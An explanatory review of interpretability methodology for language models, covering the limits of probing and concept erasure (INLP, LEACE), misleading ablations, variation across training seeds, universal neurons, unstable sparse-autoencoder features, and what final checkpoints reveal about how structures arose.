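Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but is apparently not used. The probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is removed. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since its predictions became slightly worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

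Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's 92% accuracy. But for grammatical links, the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions. Removing that many random directions also makes the predictions much worse, so the experiment shows little about whether the model uses the links.

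To check whether they had removed only the intended attribute, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra coordinates and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they restored the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% when they restored grammatical links, so removing the links must have removed other information too. The test is lenient, because adding the labels and retraining raises accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been removed.

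The paper's best-known conclusion is that probe accuracy is unrelated to an attribute's importance. The rank correlation between them was close to zero (p = 0.87), but this is weak evidence because there were only six attributes. The result also depends on how one measures importance. If we count only the loss beyond that caused by random directions, grammatical links drop from first to fourth in importance and the rank correlation becomes 0.58, which isn't statistically significant with six attributes either. The phrase boundaries show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee use, but we can't conclude from these figures that accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

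Hiding the words gives a more natural test, since BERT learned by filling in hidden words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences that the researchers inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". This pattern makes sense if BERT uses parts of speech to narrow down its choices, because there are only a few conjunctions but thousands of nouns.

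The gap between what a vector contains and what it does also appears in models other than BERT. Some newer models reason in internal vectors instead of written words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research, including 2026 studies by Aswal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, that found these "latent thoughts" often did not cause the answers that followed.

### When the removal takes out the wrong features

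Amnesic probing relies on a classifier to find the attribute, and the classifier may also use features correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can make a model seem to use an attribute that it doesn't use.

They illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts people's professions. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, p for profession and g for gender, and the classifier looks only at whether p is positive. If the two are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may read a slanted direction, such as 0.6p + 0.8g. Removing that direction changes the profession coordinate to

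new p = 0.64p − 0.48g

For someone with p = 1 and g = −2, the new value is 1.6 and the prediction stays the same. For someone with p = 1 and g = 2, the new value is −0.32, so the prediction flips. The original classifier ignored gender, but its predictions depend on gender after the attempt to remove it. Its accuracy will probably fall too, and a researcher using amnesic probing would take that drop as a sign that the classifier had been using gender all along.

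Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender can give weight to profession even when gender can be predicted perfectly from g. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If profession matches gender among those nearest examples, giving it some weight moves them further from the boundary. This increases the margin without improving accuracy, so training produces a direction slanted towards profession.

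The proof assumes that the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates, which is unlikely in a real model. So Kumar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on real text. One task was detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier on examples in which this attribute was constant, much like a control dataset, so that it would not learn to use the attribute. Removing the attribute should then have had no effect, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, repeated INLP steps eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. In two collections of tweets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

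Stopping the removal early doesn't necessarily help. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words in sentences whose length was correlated with the answer. In one version, accuracy began to fall at the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began.

Comparing with random directions wouldn't expose the error, because a random direction rarely lines up with the features a task needs, whereas a slanted probe direction systematically lines up with them. The objection is serious for language models because almost every linguistic attribute is correlated with something else that helps predict words. In BERT, for example, the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably also help distinguish individual nouns and verbs from one another.

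### Erasing with the smallest possible change

*LEACE* (2023) partly solves this problem. It replaces repeated probe training with a single formula that removes linear information about an attribute while changing the representations as little as possible.

The method relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can't do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every label. Here "better" means a lower average on a convex loss, such as the one normally used to train probes. Because the loss is convex, replacing every word's representation with the average for its label can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. If those averages are all equal, the classifier then gets the same input for every word and can only make a constant guess.

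It is therefore enough to remove the differences between the averages. LEACE does so with

new h = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the space so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that lies in directions where the labels' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the averages equal.

With 18 parts of speech, the averages differ in at most 17 directions. When the paper repeated amnesic probing on BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance afterwards. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. Removal with INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while removal with LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result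 is more credible, because the effect of removing 360 directions could easily come from losing other information.

Because its changes are small, LEACE can also remove an attribute from every layer of a model in turn. The paper reports doing this for parts of speech in seven models and gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method with a similar guarantee but larger changes raised it to 3.24, which on its own would have made parts of speech seem far more important.

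Even with LEACE, the rise in error may overstate how much the model uses part-of-speech information. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing this information raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies has an error of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so the removal probably disrupted other things too.

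The formula also does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues. If women and men in the data differ in their average value of p, LEACE has to remove that difference along with the difference in g. This can change the predictions of a classifier that uses only p and not gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that gives the same linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the labels of the main task. This should reduce the damage when the attribute and the task are correlated.

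The guarantee also has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can rank the groups correctly more often than not even when their averages are equal. Suppose one group has the value −1 nine times and 9 once, and the other has 1 nine times and −9 once. Both average zero, so by the theorem there is no linear information to remove, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that no linear classifier can.

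### Removing a part without seeing an effect

An ablation can miss a part's role when another part does the same job. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both carry the subject's number to the position where the model chooses a verb. Each adds 1 to a total for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model writes "are" if the total is positive, "is" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero.

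| Working heads | Total for a plural subject | Total for a singular subject | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| A only | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| B only | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose a model's choice of verb depends only on two heads, A and B, which contribute equally, and either is enough to get the verb right. A researcher who removes one head at a time and counts correct verbs will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Measuring the heads' combined output would show that removing one halves it. But if B doubled its output whenever A stopped working, the combined output would not change either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a finding of this kind by McGrath and colleagues (2023), the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate for an ablated component.

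Information can also return after it is removed. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from a single layer of BERT and probed the layers above it. When the words were visible, removal from one of the first seven layers left accuracy in later layers only 6 to 13 points below normal, while removal from higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. The later layers could presumably work out the parts of speech again from what remained about each word. So a small effect on BERT's output after an early removal doesn't show that BERT ignores parts of speech.

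An ablation of the finished model also can't show whether a part was needed while the model was learning.

### Effects that come from the intervention itself

The opposite mistake is to assume that a large effect comes from the lost information. *LEACE* notes that almost any intervention on a network makes it perform somewhat worse. The layers after the intervention adapted to the activations produced in training, so their response to other activations may have little to do with the attribute.

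Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 7. Setting it to zero removes any information in its variation, but also removes a constant amount that later layers rely on. Setting it to its average of 6 avoids this. But averages can still produce combinations that never occur. If one neuron is at 10 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and another does the reverse, replacing both with their averages gives 5 and 5, which matches neither kind of noun. Copying both activations from a sentence where the noun has the opposite grammatical number keeps the pair realistic, although it may not fit the rest of the original sentence.

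Comparing with random directions only partly controls for this. Removing 17 random directions from a 768-dimensional space takes away about 2% of the variance on average. The 17 directions that separate parts of speech may contain much more, and removing them would then disturb the model more. A stricter comparison would remove unrelated directions that contain the same amount of variance.

Even realistic-looking interventions can mislead. *The Dead Salmons* cites research by Makelov and colleagues (2023) in which replacing part of a representation changed the output by activating an alternate pathway. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this change that the replaced part normally controls the behaviour.

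### Several explanations that pass the same test

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to keep its parts, replace everything else with averages, and check whether the behaviour remains. In the example with two heads, "A carries the number" and "B carries the number" both pass this test. They can't both be complete explanations, but the test can't distinguish between them, so a researcher who finds A first might stop without looking for B.

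*The Dead Salmons* calls this *overdetermination*, meaning that several mechanisms could each produce the same behaviour on their own. It reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

It also cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) on *causal abstraction*, a more demanding test. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "store the subject's number, then choose the verb", and matches each of its variables to some part of the model's activations. Swapping those activations between two sentences should then change the output as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed that such methods can find explanations for random networks as well. If the researcher can match variables to activations in arbitrarily complicated ways, the matching itself may perform much of the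 computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the model never learned.

Causal tests are still useful despite these results. If an intervention changes the output in the predicted way on sentences that weren't used to find the circuit, it rules out many explanations that a probe would leave open, though it rarely leaves only one. *The Dead Salmons* recommends more targeted interventions to separate the remaining candidates. For our two heads, trying all four combinations in the table would reveal the redundancy. This soon takes a lot of computation, because each further component doubles the number of combinations. The 18 neurons in pythia-1b's agreement circuit have more than 262,000.

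### When decodability is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. If a company shares a speech model's representations and a probe can identify the speakers from them, the representations expose the speakers, even if the model never uses their identities.

The appropriate controls are then different. A comparison with random weights is no longer essential, because a leak matters even if an untrained network would have it too. A simple probe is no longer preferable, because an attacker will use the strongest one available. For the same reason, neither a failed linear probe nor linear erasure is good evidence that the data are safe. *LEACE* conjectures that, in general, there is no tractable way to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering an attribute without also damaging the representation.

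The privacy test still needs a baseline for what an attacker could guess without the representations. The probe's test recordings should also come from different sessions than its training recordings. Otherwise the probe might identify speakers by their microphone or background noise rather than their voice.

Decodability also matters when building a new classifier on a model's representations. Ravichander and colleagues recommend probes for this purpose, since the new classifier can use the information however it got there. For the same reason, someone may want to remove some of the information, such as gender. When the LEACE paper erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how unequally the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158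 after the classifier was retrained on the altered representations. The new classifier's decisions therefore need testing even when gender is no longer linearly decodable.

A third use is to check for *contamination*, where a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. If a probe can distinguish the benchmark's questions from comparable questions the model has never seen, the difference may be a trace of memorisation. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains why the comparison questions are crucial. Das and colleagues showed that several widely used test collections separate seen from unseen texts by date, so a classifier can tell them apart by topic and style without any access to the model, and a probe could rely on the same differences. Braun also reads the activations before the answer appears, because if the answer were included, the probe might detect that the question is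 easy for the model.

Even with these precautions, a result can be fragile. At each layer, Braun's method subtracts an estimate of how well a probe could separate the questions by their surface features. In one test, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.0075. But the estimate varied with the random division of the data, and when Braun accounted for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745. The method found no contamination in any of the tests it could complete, including those on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, so it may not be sensitive enough.

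Detecting contamination would show that the model was trained on the questions, but not that this inflated its score. Braun cites Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorise contaminated questions without using them to answer. Here too, whether the benchmark score can be trusted depends on whether the model uses what it has memorised.

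## Does a finding about one trained model hold for the next?

Tenney and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning, and Elazar and colleagues all studied versions of BERT that Google had released. Each group ran many sentences through the models, so their results probably hold for other sentences of the same kind. But for conclusions about BERT's architecture or training method, each version is a sample of one. Training again with a different seed would produce a different model, and testing more sentences on the released versions cannot show how different it would be.

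Suppose we train M models with different seeds and test a probe on N fresh sentences for each. The variance of the average accuracy is

V_models / M + V_sentences / (M × N)

where V_models measures how much the models' true accuracies differ, and V_sentences how much the outcome varies from one sentence to the next. If the true accuracies are around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, one model and 1,000 sentences give an estimate for the training method that is typically 3.3 points off. With 100,000 sentences, the error is still 3.0 points. Ten models with 1,000 sentences each reduce it to 1.0.

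"Repeating" a study can mean several things:

| What changes | What the repetition can show |
|---|---|
| The sentences | Whether the finding holds for other inputs to the same model |
| The seed of the probe or autoencoder | Whether the measuring tool gives the same answer twice |
| The seed of fine-tuning (further training on one task) | Whether models with the same starting point end up alike |
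| The seed of the whole training run | Whether the training method reliably produces the finding |
| The model's size, languages or family | Whether the finding extends to other training methods |

Differences between runs can also come from the test itself, because models that are equally good overall get different examples right, so some score better on a finite test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that variation came from differences in the models' overall performance.

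### Twenty-five versions of BERT

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT from scratch 25 times, changing only the random seed. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which helps explain why most researchers reuse a published copy.

They trained systems on top of each model to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They tested these systems on sentences about 60 occupations and measured how closely their gender bias followed the real share of men and women in each job. Accuracy was about the same for every seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the systems on top, but a large part came from the seed of the underlying BERT. A researcher with a single BERT could have found almost no bias or a strong one, and might have attributed either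 result to the architecture or the training text.

Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Because they compared each model with its own continuation, the differences between seeds largely cancelled out, and the drop was clear (p = 0.001).

They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, which gave an average of 0.19. To test whether this was a further improvement, they repeatedly drew random samples from both the seeds and the occupations and recalculated the difference. The p-value was 0.132. It would have been 0.005 if they had resampled only the seeds, and 0.053 with only the occupations. With 25 seeds per method, the choice of occupations added more uncertainty than the choice of seeds, so more occupations would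 have helped more than more training runs.

Other properties vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Task performance, representations and the development of the weights were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. So the number of seeds a study needs depends on what it measures.

### The same test score with different rules

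Models can differ in important ways even if they start from the same pretrained weights. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI to recognise when one sentence implies another. They varied only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that can't be solved by checking for shared words. In some pairs, the subject and object were swapped, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary test barely revealed these differences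 between models, presumably because shared words are usually a good guide to the answer there.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same models. They mixed the weights of two models A and B in varying proportions:

mixed weights = α × A + (1 − α) × B

The mixtures still had a low error on MultiNLI when both models did well on the shared-word examples or both did badly, but the error rose between the two models when one did well and the other badly. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by how well they mixed and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one behaved more as if word order didn't matter.

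Models in the larger cluster erred too, tending to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause it contains, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues also found clusters in a paraphrase task and in a task about grammatical sentences, although outliers were extremely rare in the grammar task. In the paraphrase task, further training moved some models near the boundary into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of the smaller cluster stayed there.

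The division isn't completely sharp, since models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differ in their scores on ordinary examples, though only within the narrow range that McCoy and colleagues reported. Still, an average over seeds can describe models poorly when they follow different rules, and a study with few seeds can miss one cluster entirely. If a fifth of all runs ended up in the smaller cluster, a study of five runs would have about a one in three chance of missing it, and a study of ten runs about one in nine.

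### Which neurons come back?

Fine-tuned copies of one BERT start with the same neurons, so if neuron 221 has a certain role in one copy, neuron 221 is a reasonable place to look for that role in another. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separate pretraining runs. They are arbitrary, because swapping two feed-forward neurons along with all their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Researchers therefore have to match neurons from different runs by what they respond to.

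*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seeds. For each neuron in the first model, the paper finds the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averages these correlations. The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will often correlate fairly well by luck, so the paper subtracts the average it gets after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of them. It calls a neuron *universal* if the difference is above 0.5, a threshold it acknowledges is arbitrary.

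In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160m (1.26%) but higher in the small GPT-2 (4.16%). The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but three models are too few to tell, especially as Pythia-160m has a low share despite being about as small as the small GPT-2.

Universal neurons were easier to interpret than most. Many activated rarely but strongly, as expected of a neuron that responds to a single thing. Some responded to a comma in the previous position, others to medical text, plurals or places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that ablating universal neurons significantly increased prediction error, and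 that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

Kinds of neuron recurred across models much more reliably than individual neurons did. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that promote particular words became more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that suppress particular words outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

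Only a small share of neurons are universal, but the others may still represent features that other models share. Each run may spread the same features over different combinations of neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss this.

### Mechanisms with different parts

The attention heads that matter most for a task can also be in different layers when a model is trained from a different random seed. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 directed an average of 76% of its attention at the ambiguous noun to the preceding word, which settled the meaning. They repeated the analysis on the model's other seeds, and according to Biderman and colleagues, the layers that contained the most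 important heads varied from seed to seed.

We therefore have to say what counts as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways components in two models can correspond. They may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. Trott tested this framework on heads that attend to the previous token, using several seeds of Pythia models at four sizes. The heads developed in very similar ways across seeds, but their positions matched less well. Yao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a few late heads carried grammatical number in all ten of their pythia-410m seeds.

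Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for a whole mechanism in Pythia models of different sizes. A model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the mechanism they tested, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. A fourth group lowers the probability of names that have already appeared.

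To measure how much each step mattered, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for it and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have influenced the same step. The first effect was generally more than 50% of the second, and more than 70% for the heads that directly affect the choice of name. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition. During a single training run, individual heads could gain or lose a role while the mechanism stayed the same.

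This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular set of heads. Tigges and colleagues did not compare random seeds, but models of different sizes can't share their initial weights, so the similarity also suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on particular initial weights. However, they looked for types of head that researchers had already described in other models, which makes a familiar mechanism easier to find than an unfamiliar one. All the models also came from one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions.

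In some known cases, the mechanism itself varies between trained models. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which another team trained hundreds of small models and linked differences in their attention patterns to differences in how they handled unfamiliar inputs. Biderman and colleagues argue that "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description for a scientific theory. A more general description helps only if it still holds in the next model, which experiments must test.

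### When the measuring tool varies

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's features regardless of how they are spread across neurons, but the features they find also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than an older type with an L1 penalty.

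The language model was the same every time, so these differences don't show whether another Llama would have learned other features. They are more like the differences Vaddi and Vaddi found when they retrained a classifier on the same data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

Two autoencoders can also learn different individual features while capturing the same structure. Suppose a model arranges some attribute in a circle, as GPT-2 does with the days of the week. One autoencoder might learn latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets lie in the same plane, but each latent's closest match in the other set is 60 degrees away, with a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so comparing latents one at a time would probably count none of them as shared.

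*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) showed with artificial data that autoencoders can recover the right low-dimensional space but divide it differently with each seed. In real language models, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. The 30% figure therefore probably understates how reliable autoencoders are for the features that most affect the model's output.

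### Other sizes, languages and families

A small model may lack abilities that a larger one has. Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the informative word and the noun, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and also replaced adjectives with verbs. The heads they had identified in pythia-14m performed poorly after these changes, while several in pythia-410m still attended to the informative word. A researcher who studied only the smaller model might have concluded that Pythia models rely on the word's position.

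Findings can also differ between languages within a single model. White and colleagues' linear probe recovered fewer grammatical links from multilingual BERT in Tamil than in English. Biderman and colleagues object that most research on "language models" is about models trained mainly on English.

Even a measure that works well on one family may fail on another. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how far models share representations across languages. They used ten languages and 21 models from five families. One measure, *dominance*, is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Another, *local overlap*, depends on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Holmström and colleagues also trained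 the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages:

| Model | Dominance | Local overlap | Score in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

XGLM has the same dominance score as OPT, which learned mostly from English text, yet XGLM does almost as well as BLOOM in other languages. Comparing BLOOM with OPT alone would therefore make dominance look like a better measure than it is. The score is probably misleading because dominance uses only the directions that contain 98% of the variance, and BLOOM has two such directions at the layer in question while XGLM has 1,702. Across all 21 models, local overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in other languages.

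### When one model is enough

A company that wants to know whether its deployed chatbot gives biased answers may argue that models trained with other seeds are irrelevant, because all its customers use the same weights. Biderman and colleagues, who want researchers to study training, accept that explanations of a single model's output are useful for product assurance and compliance.

The reply is sound for claims about what that model's neurons respond to, what a probe can decode from it, and what information it uses. When the question is about one particular model, an average over seeds is the wrong thing to measure. If a company deploys one of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, it needs to know whether that model scores 0% or 66% on the swapped sentences, and it can't learn that from the average score of the other 99.

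An audit still has to account for variation in the inputs and the measuring tool. The auditor needs enough sentences of the kinds customers write, and should check that retraining the probe or autoencoder with a new seed leads to the same conclusion. If researchers have tested the method only on other models, the experience with XGLM is a reason to test it again on this one.

The reply also doesn't cover claims about the training method. If one of Sellam and colleagues' models had a bias correlation of 0.1, its developer could report that figure but couldn't promise that the same method would produce another model with so little bias. The audit also stops applying once the developer changes the weights. Even fine-tuning requires new tests, since all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models began as the same BERT and came to differ through fine-tuning.

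## What does the final checkpoint leave out about how a structure arose?

The weights of a finished model contain no record of when a structure formed or what it did for the model at the time. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra uses analogies from evolutionary biology to describe what such a structure might be. It may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, if it mattered earlier in training but has since lost most of its function. It may be a side effect that never mattered, like most junk DNA. It may have been needed before something else could develop, as sensitivity to light had to exist before a complex eye could. Or it may compete with another structure, as a strong sense of smell can make an animal rely less on sight.

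In the simplest cases, two experiments would separate these possibilities:

| The structure is | Removing it from the finished model | Preventing it throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Vestigial | Little changes | The model may learn less well |
| A side effect | Little changes | Little changes |
| A precondition for something else | Little changes, if the later structure no longer needs it | The later structure doesn't form |
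| A competitor of something else | The model gets worse, if it relies on the structure | The alternative forms, and the model may end up better |

A researcher who has only the final weights can run only the first experiment, which can't distinguish between the first three rows of the table. Real results are also less clear-cut than those in the table, because removing even a useless part can disturb the layers after it.

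According to Saphra, language models behave like n-gram models early in training and show more linguistic patterns later, so parts that served the early strategy could remain after the strategy changes.

### Grammar or frequent word pairs?

Hewitt and Manning found with the structural probe that words close together in a parse tree have representations that are close together. Saphra uses this kind of result as an example in an essay in The Gradient. It may not mean that the model groups words by grammar, because grammatical neighbours also tend to occur together often. In the essay's sentence "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" may have similar representations just because "football match" is a common phrase, while "uncle" and "football" rarely appear together.

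Saphra thinks the order in which some models learn supports the grammatical explanation. LSTMs and transformers encode local information first, and they learn longer dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This evidence is indirect, because a model that learned only frequent word pairs would probably also start with local ones. It could also help to test whether, in the finished model, the words in a rare but grammatical phrase such as "marmalade match" are as close as those in "football match", which frequency alone couldn't explain.

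### Which attribute will a model learn to rely on?

Saphra also argues that we can learn little about a model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer one solution when the training data fit several, by finding an attribute in the finished model. She cites *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), in which Lovering, Jha and colleagues measured how easily a model could learn an attribute before fine-tuning, and used this to predict whether it would rely on the attribute afterwards.

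Lovering and colleagues wanted to know why a model would use a worse cue when a better one was available. They had in mind BERT's reliance on shared words in the study by McCoy and colleagues. In MultiNLI, 90% of the training pairs with overlapping words were implications, so the cue usually worked. Probes suggested that BERT also had the grammatical information to do better.

The researchers began with a small LSTM with no pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. Half of the sequences contained a 2 and had a target attribute, such as containing a 1. The other half had neither. The correct answer depended on the target attribute, but the LSTM could do equally well by detecting a 2. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the data with sequences that contained a 2 but lacked the target attribute, which made the 2 a less reliable cue.

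To measure how easy each attribute was to learn, they used Voita and Titov's online code, but let training change all of the network's weights instead of freezing them:

| Target attribute | Code length for the target | Code length for "contains a 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 kilobits | 0.36 kilobits |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 kilobits | 0.42 kilobits |
| Has two equal neighbours | 242 kilobits | 0.37 kilobits |
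| First and last numbers are equal | 398 kilobits | 0.37 kilobits |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier takes 200 kilobits, so for the last two attributes, using the classifier took more bits than sending the labels directly. Lovering and colleagues explain this as overfitting on the small early blocks.

When the target was "contains a 1", replacing 0.1% of the data, about 200 sequences, was enough for the LSTM to stop making mistakes. When the target was "first and last numbers are equal", it kept relying on the 2 even when much of the data contradicted this cue. The LSTM needed more evidence to stop relying on the easy cue when the alternative was harder to learn.

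The researchers then built 20 sets of English sentences for judging grammaticality, with cues such as sentence length, and fine-tuned models including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. They report statistically significant correlations in the same direction. In a summary, Lovering and colleagues add that the work did not show causation. One could test for it by training a model on parsing, which should make syntactic attributes easier to extract, and then checking whether the model relies on them more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the question to fine-tuning with rewards and found a similar bias.

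For a pretrained model, this measurement uses only the last checkpoint before fine-tuning. It helps explain the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning starts from that checkpoint. A probe applied after fine-tuning could find both attributes without showing which was easier to learn.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found a similar gap in pretraining. The researchers pretrained RoBERTa on four amounts of text, with three seeds for each, and also tested the released version. In 3,471 fine-tuning runs, they tested which attributes the models could represent and which they used when either a linguistic attribute or a surface one would fit the data. Models could represent both kinds after relatively little pretraining, and most scored close to the maximum. But they began to favour the linguistic attributes only after more than a billion words, and how strongly they did so varied considerably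 between pairs of attributes. Two models with equally good probe results could therefore generalise differently because one was pretrained on more text.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The best evidence for vestigial neurons comes from networks that classify images. In these studies, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer. The channel responds to the same pattern at every position in an image, and the neuron's activation is the channel's average response over those positions. Many of these neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to the rest.

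Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need these neurons by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean neuron selectivity

They measured neuron selectivity with the index described earlier, the difference between class means divided by their sum. A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. Unlike an ablation, the penalty acts while the network is still learning. They trained 20 networks for each setting:

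| Network and images | Reduction in mean neuron selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20 times | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 5 times | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 10 times | Fell by about 1% |

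Rewarding neuron selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, a strong reward cut it to about 25%.

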